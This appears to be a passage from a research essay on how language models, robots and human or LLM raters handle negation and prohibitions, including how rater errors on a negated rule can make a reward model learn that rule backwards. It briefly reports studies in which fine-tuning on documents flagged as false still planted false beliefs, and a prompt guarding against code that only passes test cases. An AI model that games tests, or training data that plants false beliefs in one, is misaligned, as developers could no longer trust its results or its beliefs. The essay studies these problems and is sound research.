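Robots are a much more extreme example of systems acting on what an instruction names. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images and a written command into movements. Developers train most of these models on commands that say what to do. The researchers built ten simulated scenarios with commands such as "place any food except the chips on the plate", and counted a trial as a success only if the robot completed the task and respected the exclusion.

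The table shows the results for π0.5, one of the three models the researchers tested. NegaAlign, their own method, adds small layers that learn to treat a negated command like a positive command that satisfies it.

| Version of π0.5 | Success on positive commands | Success on negated commands |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on positive commands | 92.8% | 2.6% |
| Same model, with commands rewritten as positive | 71.6% | 55.7% |
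| Same model, with NegaAlign | 92.5% | 88.5% |
| Trained on demonstrations of both kinds | 91.4% | 88.6% |

A success rate of 2.6% is far worse than guessing. A robot picking at random among a hamburger, fries and chips would obey "except the chips" two times in three. The robot that scored 2.6% usually succeeded with positive commands, so clumsiness can't explain the difference, and it must often have picked up the object it was told to leave.

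This looks like matching, but a simple explanation is that the robot had seen only positive commands in training. In a positive command, the named object is the one to handle, so the robot could follow every command without learning what "except" does.

The weakness was also easy to correct. NegaAlign trained 11.6 million of the system's 3.7 billion parameters in 4.6 hours and needed no new demonstrations, while training on demonstrations of both kinds took 180 hours. On a physical robot arm, NegaAlign raised the success rate with negated commands from 12.4% to 88.8% over five household tasks. But the researchers adapted the model to a given set of negated commands, so it is unclear how well the model would handle an unfamiliar kind of exclusion.

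### Training on claims marked as false

Negation can also fail during training, when a model learns from a text instead of following an instruction. *Negation Neglect* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model (training it further) on documents that flag a claim as false raised the model's belief in that claim from 2.5% to 88.6%.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) describes a similar result. The researchers trained models on documents that opened with a notice saying they were synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. When asked directly, the models easily recognized that such documents were untrustworthy. Training on them could still strengthen the false belief, although the notice weakened the effect.

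The models did not come to believe the false facts, however, when the training conversations began with an instruction to pretend that those facts were true. A likely reason is that this instruction explains why the rest of the text treats the facts as true. A warning at the top doesn't explain that, so the model can still predict the text better by believing them.

These findings suggest that developers should not rely on a label such as "this is false" when they choose training material. They don't show that a model will ignore "do not" in a prompt.

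### Saying what to do instead

Common advice is to replace a prohibition with a positive instruction. *Claude 4 Prompt Engineering Best Practices*, a blog's copy of Anthropic's guide to its Claude 4 models, recommends telling Claude what to do instead of what not to do, for example by describing the format the user wants rather than writing "Do not use Markdown".

The guide still uses some prohibitions, but it adds a reason or says what to do instead. Another of its examples keeps the words "never use ellipses" and explains that a text-to-speech program will read the answer aloud and won't be able to pronounce them. In a sample prompt for programming tasks, Anthropic tells the model not to write code that works only for the test cases, and then tells it to implement logic that solves the general problem.

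The robot experiment directly tested positive rewording. A small vision-language model used the scene to rewrite each negated command as a positive one, which raised success from 2.6% to 55.7%. This worked much better for exclusions based on an attribute (94%) than for relative comparisons (25.5%). Success with positive commands fell by 21 percentage points, probably because the model sometimes changed commands that were already fine. Rewording helped only when the new command named the right object.

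*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) suggests that the advice also applies to programming. Models followed more than 99% of constraints that matched their usual way of writing code, and the rate was 9.3 percentage points lower for constraints that went against it. The study concludes that "use X" appears easier to follow than "do not use Y", but it did not test whether rewriting a ban as "use Z instead" improves compliance. People also tend to forbid what a model keeps doing, so prohibitions may look harder to follow than positive instructions partly because they oppose stronger habits.

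Rewording a prohibition as a positive instruction works best when the prohibition leaves one obvious alternative, as "not an even number" does. If it leaves many, the positive version usually changes the request.

| Prohibition | Possible positive version | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use capital letters | Write in lower case | Almost nothing |
| Do not use Markdown | Write in plain paragraphs | Plain-text lists are no longer allowed |
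| Do not say "Paris" | Say "the French capital" | One replacement becomes compulsory |
| Do not delete any files | Only read the files | Editing and creating files are no longer allowed |
| Do not reveal the password | None | The ban allows every reply without the password |

A list of permitted actions can still be a good substitute for prohibitions when the task needs only a few actions. For a broad task, the list would be too long or would leave out useful actions. *Abs-E, Or, Speak Only Positively* describes an attempt to have a language model rewrite ordinary English without negation. Many natural statements proved very hard to express that way, and the essay concludes that the idea probably can't work outside narrow areas such as technical documentation.

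Rana proposes other ways to avoid naming a banned word, such as writing "Do not mention any cities" or describing the word by its rhyme, but has not tested them. They might help where naming the word made the model more likely to use it, but Rana does not expect them to help where the ban was too weak. "Do not mention any cities" also bans much more than "Paris". The Taboo players improved a lot when the prompt named the forbidden words, so it makes sense to keep an exact ban in the prompt and add an acceptable alternative, unless a test shows that naming the word causes trouble.

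### Reminders, second attempts and filters

Reminding a model to watch for negation has had small and inconsistent effects. Barreto and Jana (2025), in *This is not a Disimprovement*, asked models to judge about 90,000 sentences as true or false. They added either a warning, such as "Pay attention to any negation", or a persona, such as an expert in analysing negation.

The largest gain in overall accuracy was 3.17 percentage points, from 57.8% to 60.9%, for a small model from IBM. For Qwen2.5-14B, one warning raised accuracy from 66.9% to 68.6%, but the other warning and both personas lowered it. Swapping the order of the warning and the question changed the accuracy of two other Qwen models by more than two points, so some of the gains may have little to do with the content of the reminder.

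The IBM model made a much larger gain, 25.14 points, on sentences with misleading content, such as "A use may be a document in certain contexts". But its score rose from 7.2% to only 32.4%, which is still worse than guessing between two answers. If most of these sentences share the same correct answer, a general shift towards that answer would raise the score without better understanding. The task also involves judging statements, so the result doesn't show that a warning makes a model more likely to obey a ban.

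There is better evidence for giving the model time to reason, as gpt-oss-20b's Taboo results show. But when Vasileva told three models to plan before writing, the planning did not reliably help them handle more constraints. Asking them to check and revise their answers raised the share of fully correct answers by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not change it for Claude 4.7 Opus.

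For a banned word, a program can check the answer and ask for another if the word appears. If each attempt independently had a 44% chance of failing, all five of five attempts would fail less than 2% of the time (0.44⁵). Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that fails on a prompt tends to fail on it again. In Vasileva's test, choosing the best of five answers raised success by at most 22 to 24 points, whereas independent attempts would have raised it by 51 to 54.

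Software can also prevent a model from producing the word at all. Candussio and colleagues tried two versions of this with Gemma 3 4B, which then obeyed the Taboo rules in 98.5% and 96.4% of its descriptions. Most of the remaining errors involved the word the model was supposed to describe, which the software had not blocked. In one version, the word was somewhat easier to guess from these descriptions than from those written with the ordinary prompt. But blocking works only for things a program can recognize, so it can stop a model from writing a particular password but not from giving away a secret in its own words.

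### From the card task to obeying instructions

The card task does not measure whether a model obeys prohibitions. For "If A then not 3", the named 3 is a correct choice, but when an instruction says not to write a word, the named word is always the wrong choice. A model could therefore pick the named cards and still avoid writing a prohibited word.

A model that matches on the cards won't necessarily do what an instruction forbids. Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b both matched on deontic rules in Abe and colleagues' experiment, but they obeyed the Taboo rules more than 90% of the time (gpt-oss-20b with reasoning on). The tasks are too different to compare the numbers directly.

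The card results justify testing an instruction in more than one form. A model that matches can succeed when a rule contains "not" and fail when it doesn't, and the robots did the reverse. Success with one form is therefore weak evidence that a model understands the instruction's structure.

Conditional prohibitions, such as "if the customer is not a member, do not offer the discount", are also worth testing, because on descriptive rules even the reasoning models made most of their extra card choices when the antecedent contained "not". Models follow bans on a single word well, but those bans have no antecedent to misread.

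## What follows for people and models that judge outputs

Developers also use rules containing "not" to judge what a model has written. For example, a rater might check whether a reply to a medical question obeys the rule "must not give a dosage". If raters are prone to matching bias, they might look mainly for what the rule names, or even credit a reply for containing it. No published study appears to have tested raters for this directly, so any claim about this bias in raters is inferred from other tasks.

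### From choosing cards to scoring replies

That inference is weak because people in the card task decide which evidence to look at, whereas a rater has the whole reply and must decide whether it passes. Attention to the named item can make that decision easier. For example, if a rule forbids dosages, a rater who searches for them because the rule mentions them is looking for what would break the rule.

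The same habit could cause mistakes when a rule names only what is allowed. Under the rule "give only general advice", a rater may pass a reply with plenty of general advice and overlook a dosage in the fourth paragraph, because the rule doesn't mention dosages. If matching affects only what raters notice, they should miss more violations of rules like this one than of prohibitions.

If "not" had too little effect on the verdict itself, prohibitions would be the riskier kind of rule, because the rater would notice the forbidden dosage but count it in the reply's favour. Most of the available evidence is about this failure to reverse an answer, and it tells us little about what raters notice.

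Applying a conditional rule is more like the card task. Suppose the rule is "if the user has not seen a doctor, the reply must recommend a visit". A reply to someone who has already seen a doctor can't break this rule, even if it recommends another visit. But Nakamura and Kawaguchi's students judged the equivalent letter–number pair to break the rule 35% of the time, so raters might wrongly penalize such a reply.

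### Wrong answers to negated questionnaire items

Survey researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. Many questionnaires mix statements such as "I am talkative" with reversed ones such as "I am not talkative", partly to detect people who agree with everything. In *Assessing three sources of misresponse to reversed likert items*, Swain, Weathers and Niedrich (2008) measured how often people answered both kinds of statement on the same side of the scale's midpoint. The rate averaged about 20% across four experiments and some published data.

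Swain and colleagues argue that people compare a statement with their own belief in several mental steps, and make more errors when there are more steps. The errors and response times did not fit carelessness or a habit of agreeing. Their explanation resembles Clark and Chase's account of how people check a sentence against a picture. In *Misresponse to survey questions*, Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters (2018) tracked people's eye movements and also concluded that difficulty may matter more, relative to inattention, than researchers had assumed.

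However, the 20% figure is not a good estimate for raters. IEA's *To Mix or Not to Mix Positively and Negatively Worded Items* (2024) lists studies that flagged between 1% and 36% of respondents for answering opposite statements too similarly. The studies used different methods and sampled both children and adults.

The word "not" may not be the main source of difficulty. In the slides *Misresponse to Survey Questions*, Baumgartner compares four ways of asking about extraversion. The table shows each item's factor loading, a measure of how strongly people's answers reflect the trait. If the wording made no difference, the four loadings should be similar.

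| Item | Contains "not"? | Uses the opposite word? | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative | No | No | 1.17 |
| Not talkative | Yes | No | 0.75 |
| Quiet | No | Yes | 0.36 |
| Not quiet | Yes | Yes | 0.45 |

The two items with "not" have an average loading 0.17 lower than the two without it, but the interval includes zero (−0.58 to 0.24). Using the opposite word lowered the average by 0.55, and that interval excludes zero (−0.97 to −0.15). So a questionnaire writer who replaced "not talkative" with "quiet" might get worse answers. Some inconsistent answers may be sensible. *Why Do People Agree With Both Regular and Reversed Items?* points out that a person of average height can reasonably deny being either tall or short.

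The survey evidence shows that people who are paying attention can still fail to reverse their answer when a statement is negated. It doesn't show that they favour what a statement names, since someone who gives the same answer to "talkative" and "not talkative" may have lost track of which answer means what. People also answer these items from memory and self-knowledge, whereas a rater can check the text.

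### Raters who check what an image should leave out

The nearest evidence about raters comes from *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether image generators obey prompts such as "a photo of a non-wooden bench". Three people checked each of 600 images against the requirements in its prompt. All three gave the same answer for 88% of affirmative requirements and 70% of negated ones. After correcting for chance, agreement was 73.0 for affirmative requirements and 60.2 for negated ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

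The experiment by Elfatairy and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that negation is harder for people too. They phrased every question affirmatively. For the non-wooden bench, raters only had to say whether the bench was wooden, and the researchers then counted "no" as the correct answer. The affirmative group also appears to include easy questions about whether an object was present. Raters may have disagreed about negated requirements simply because the images were harder to classify.

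The researchers did vary the wording for eight models that answer questions about images. When they asked "Is the bench non-wooden?" instead of "Is the bench wooden?", every model's agreement with the human verdicts fell, by 1.3 to 18.8 points on the same 100-point measure. A model that understood both questions would always give them opposite answers. Qwen3-VL-32B, which agreed best with people on the affirmative questions, gave opposite answers 77.5% of the time, and the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B only 40.7% of the time.

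### Agreeing with "should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *When Prohibitions Become Permissions*, examined how "not" affects models' opinions about what someone should do. They gave 16 models 14 ethical dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" in some trials and "He should not rob the store" in others. (Two longer forms of statement also mentioned the goal of saving his daughter.)

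To compare the answers, Elkins and Chun converted them to a common scale, a step they call normalization. Agreeing that he should rob the store counts as endorsing the robbery, and so does disagreeing that he should not. If *d* is 1 for "agree" and 0 for "disagree", then

endorsement = *d* for "should", and 1 − *d* for "should not".

A model with a stable opinion should have the same endorsement rate for both statements, which means its rates of agreement with them should add up to 100%. For example, if it agrees with "should" 30% of the time, it should agree with "should not" 70% of the time. The table gives the published endorsement rates and the rates of agreement they imply.

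| Models | Endorsement, "should" | Endorsement, "should not" | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" | Sum of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 34% | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 21% | 37% | 79% | 116% |
| Four small open models | 24% | 77% | 24% | 23% | 47% |

The small models disagreed with roughly three-quarters of the statements, whether or not these contained "not". Disagreeing with a statement that opposes an action counts as approving of the action, so the 77% makes the models seem to approve of an action more than three times as often when the statement opposed it. A general habit of answering "disagree" would produce much the same result, so this isn't evidence that the models were drawn to the action named in the statement.

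The averages also hide large differences between dilemmas. In the robbery dilemma, the US models' endorsement rate rose from 40% to 98%, meaning they rejected nearly every statement that the man should not rob the store. In a military dilemma, the small models' rate was 100% for both statements, which Elkins and Chun take as a sign that the models ignored "not". But if those figures are normalized like the rest, a model that handled "not" correctly would produce an unchanged rate.

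The first version of the paper presented the results as evidence that models turn prohibitions into permissions. In the revised version, Elkins and Chun narrowed this claim and said the test measures how stable a model's stated opinions are, not whether the model follows instructions. The models also had to choose "agree" or "disagree" before writing their reasons, so the results concern immediate answers.

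Human coding weakened the original claim further. Two trained annotators read 198 of the responses, including the written reasons. Of the 102 responses that the binary measure counted as endorsements, 39 (38%) were not, and 25 of these opposed the action. With all 16 models weighted equally, endorsement under the binary measure is about 28% for "should" and 42% for "should not". After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Elkins and Chun estimate the true rates at 34% and 26%. The sample is small, but the apparent rise in endorsement may come entirely from the binary measure.

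In 26 of the 198 responses, the model's decision contradicted the reasons it gave. A rater who read only the reasons in those responses would be wrong about what the model had decided.

### Why an LLM judge may miss the error

Elkins and Chun also tested whether a language model could replace the annotators. GPT-4o mini classified 81% of the responses correctly, and did well when a response clearly supported or opposed the action. But it misclassified every response that was uncertain, refused to answer or merely called the action permissible. Its average score across the five categories was therefore (0.88 + 0.88 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5, or about 0.35, half of what the researchers required. This judge would probably have identified many of the 25 responses that opposed the action, but it would have misclassified those that took no side.

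A judge can also misread the rule it is applying. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, wrote 12 criteria for emotional support conversations, each in an affirmative and a negated version with the same meaning. Six low-cost models reached different verdicts on the two versions 12% of the time with English criteria and 14% with Korean criteria. If two verdicts on the same requirement differ, at least one must be wrong, so at least 6% of the English verdicts were errors. Some of the disagreement was random, because the models sometimes changed their verdict when given an identical request.

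One of the Korean items stated that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarized, then marked the item as violated. A developer who checked only the model's description of the evidence would have missed the error. However, the item contains both "not" and "without", so it is harder to interpret than "must not give a dosage".

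Stronger judges may rarely make this mistake. For comparison, Han and Kim tested Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning on, using a set of short conversations. Its verdict never changed between the affirmative and negated versions in English, and changed 3.5% of the time in Korean. The six cheaper models had reasoning turned off or set to the lowest level, so Han and Kim can't tell whether Opus did better because of its reasoning or its size. Another Claude model wrote the criteria, and no person checked them.

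Reversing a criterion's meaning is a more direct test. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed criteria for medical conversations but left the replies unchanged, so every verdict should have reversed too. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the verdict reversed for 17% of replies from one model and 32% of replies from another. For 82% of the first model's replies, the judge found the criterion unmet both before and after the reversal. The small models in Elkins and Chun's test similarly disagreed with most statements and their negations.

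This judge's problems went beyond negation. When Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion and replaced a reply that satisfied it with one that violated it, the verdict changed correctly in only 38% of cases. They also found that words such as "not" and "fail" were more common in criteria that the judge marked as failed. These words may push the judge towards a negative verdict, but those criteria may also have been harder to satisfy.

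Some errors by more capable judges look more like matching. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a criterion that asked a programmer to combine similar software tests. GPT-5.4 noticed some combined tests and passed the work, although other tests were still repetitive. On a different task, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly failed an answer that described the right safety measure because the answer did not explicitly call it a necessary mitigation. Both judges seem to have relied on whether the output contained what the criterion named. But these are selected examples, so they can't show how often such errors occur.

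The usual checks on LLM judges may not reveal matching bias when instructions contain negation. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for 12 kinds of bias, including preferences for longer replies and for replies in a certain position, but none of the 12 concerns negation.

### When agreement is misleading

Developers often validate an LLM judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that this is weak evidence when the human judgements may be invalid. For example, suppose a criterion is confusingly worded, and a person and the judge both misread it for the same 20 of 100 replies. They agree on all 100, but each is right about only 80. If each had misread it for 20% of the replies independently, they would agree on only 68% (0.8² + 0.2²), and the judge would look much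 worse despite being just as accurate.

Making judges agree more with each other doesn't necessarily make them agree more with human experts. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a language model rewrite the criteria on which five LLM judges disagreed most. For news summaries, this raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but did not detectably change their agreement with human experts. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement improved by the researchers' standards.

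### How errors reach a reward model

Developers can use ratings to train a reward model, which then scores outputs while another model learns to produce outputs with higher scores. In a common version, raters see two replies and choose the better one. The reward model learns a score *r* for each reply so that the difference between the scores predicts the raters' choices:

P(A beats B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B).

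If raters choose reply A with probability *p*, the difference that fits their choices best is

*r*_A − *r*_B = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Suppose response A obeys the rule "must not give a dosage", response B breaks it, and they are otherwise equally good. If raters wrongly choose B 20% of the time, A's learned advantage is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. The table shows this advantage at different error rates when developers use one rater or the majority choice of three raters who make independent errors. If each rater is wrong with probability *e*, the majority is wrong with probability 3*e*² − 2*e*³.

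| Error rate of one rater | Learned advantage of A | Error rate of the majority | Learned advantage of A, majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 2.8% | 3.55 |
| 20% | 1.39 | 10.4% | 2.15 |
| 40% | 0.41 | 35.2% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | −0.41 | 64.8% | −0.61 |

When the raters' error rate is below 50%, errors reduce the scoring advantage that a reply gets for obeying the rule. With an advantage of 0.41, the reward model still scores the reply that obeys the rule higher, but another feature that raters like, such as a friendlier tone, could easily outweigh it. When the error rate is above 50%, the reward model learns to give the higher score to the reply that breaks the rule, and taking a majority vote among raters increases that reply's advantage.

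An average error rate could hide such a reversal. If a tenth of the comparisons depend on a confusing prohibition, and raters get 60% of those wrong but only 10% of the others, the overall error rate is 15%. That looks acceptable even though the reward model is learning one rule backwards.

The survey results and Han and Kim's averages give little reason to expect people or LLM judges to be wrong about prohibitions in general more than half the time. An error rate that high is more plausible for a single badly worded criterion, especially with an LLM judge, because one model may apply the same misreading to thousands of replies.

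A majority vote helps only to the extent that raters make different mistakes. If the wording misleads all three raters about the same 20% of comparisons, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time, rather than the 10.4% expected if their errors were independent. LLM judges often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined the most confident errors of Jev, a model that chooses a verdict without writing text. On those items, three ordinary LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected from independent errors. The study did not separate criteria with negation from the rest, but it shows that adding judges may do little to correct a shared misreading.

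### Reasons to expect a small effect

Raters have some advantages over people who solve the card puzzle. They can see the whole reply, so they don't have to work out what a hidden side might show. When Wason's participants judged complete letter–number pairs, all of them identified the pair that broke the rule. A rule about one reply, such as "must not give a dosage", also has no "if" part to misread.

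Professional raters can take their time and use a checklist. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), physicians wrote criteria that each covered one expected or prohibited behaviour, and other physicians settled disputes about the wording. Raters who use such a list don't have to remember a long set of rules or decide which ones matter.

There is also little evidence that a criterion's wording explains most disagreement between experts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that 81.8% of the variation in physicians' verdicts remained after accounting for differences between physicians and between criteria. Wording differs between criteria, so its overall effect should fall within the other 18.2%. But wording that misled every physician in the same way would not appear as disagreement.

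These are good reasons to think that raters handle short, simple prohibitions well. They apply less well to long replies, where a rater has to search for violations, and to conditional rules. Extra time may not be enough, as it wasn't for Nakamura and Kawaguchi's students. A checklist doesn't help if an item is confusing.

### Writing and checking criteria

One remedy is to word criteria affirmatively, which Han and Kim recommend where possible. However, replacing "must not give a dosage" with "must give only general advice" removes "dosage", the word raters need to know what to look for. It also changes the requirement, as positive rewording often does in prompts.

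It is often better to ask whether the prohibited thing is present. Raters answer "Does the reply give a dosage?", and software converts "yes" into a penalty. This keeps the useful word, "dosage", and the rater doesn't have to reverse the answer. Elfatairy and colleagues used this approach for their human raters. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark for legal tasks, similarly tells the judge to mark a negative criterion as "met" when the answer contains the problem.

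The label "met" can also confuse judges because it sounds like praise. The judge's instructions in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) explain at length that a good response should receive "false" on an undesirable criterion. A label such as "problem present" would probably need less explanation.

Examples of violations can also help, particularly if they include one that doesn't use the rule's own words. For instance, "Take two tablets every six hours" gives a dosage without using the word "dosage". In Han and Kim's short test conversations, adding one example that satisfied the item and one that violated it raised agreement between judges on negated items from 0.78 to 0.85 in English and from 0.51 to 0.56 in Korean. It's unclear whether the examples made the verdicts more accurate, because Han and Kim had no human verdicts for comparison.

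Polarity pairs can reveal errors that a single question would miss. A rater could judge both "The reply gives a dosage" and "The reply does not give a dosage" at different points in the session. Suppose the rater is wrong about the affirmative statement 5% of the time and the negated one 20% of the time, and these errors are independent. The two answers will conflict for 23% of replies, which someone else can review. Both answers will be wrong for 1% of replies, so the error rate among the replies without a conflict is about 1.3%.

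Real errors would overlap more than this. Someone who doesn't think "two tablets" counts as a dosage will give consistent but wrong answers to both statements. Asking twice also takes more work, and the negated statements may introduce errors of their own. Weijters and Baumgartner, in *Misresponse to reversed and negated items in surveys*, recommend that questionnaire writers keep using reversed items, but with caution. For ratings, using polarity pairs on a small sample may be enough to find the criteria that need rewriting.

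A program can replace the rater when the criterion is a banned word, but few criteria are that simple. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim's procedure let a model assign a criterion to one of four automatic checks, such as a test for repeated phrases, but the model found no suitable check for any of the 75 criteria. A program that looked for dosages by searching for "mg" would find many of them, but it would miss "two tablets" and might flag a warning that no one should take 500 mg.

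### An experiment on raters

An experiment could distinguish matching's effect on what raters notice from a failure to apply "not". Raters would check recipes against one of two rules with the same practical meaning: "Give every measurement in metric units" or "Do not give any measurement in imperial units". Half the recipes would use only metric units, and the other half would be identical except for one measurement in ounces. The table shows how raters with different tendencies would respond.

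| Tendency | "Give every measurement in metric units" | "Do not give any measurement in imperial units" |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the rule correctly | Notices the ounces and fails the recipe | Notices the ounces and fails the recipe |
| Attends mainly to the named units | Misses the ounces more often | Misses the ounces less often |
| Gives "not" too little weight | Makes no extra errors | May pass the recipe with ounces and fail the metric one |

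A second set of recipes would swap the roles of metric and imperial units, so that familiarity with either system couldn't explain the result. Raters would also mark the measurement on which they based their verdict. This would show whether someone who passed a faulty recipe had overlooked the ounces or had noticed them and applied the rule backwards.

If raters missed 20% of violations under one rule and 15% under the other, the experiment would need about 900 independent verdicts per rule on faulty recipes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if each rater judged several recipes, because one person's verdicts are not independent.

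The researchers could then show other raters both versions of a recipe and ask which one follows the rule better. The share of wrong choices would replace the error rate now assumed in the reward-model calculation. LLM judges could do the same tasks, with and without reasoning.

The result would also help developers choose how to word their criteria. If raters missed more violations under the affirmative rule, rewriting prohibitions in positive terms would make ratings less accurate, even if it made the rules easier for a model to follow.
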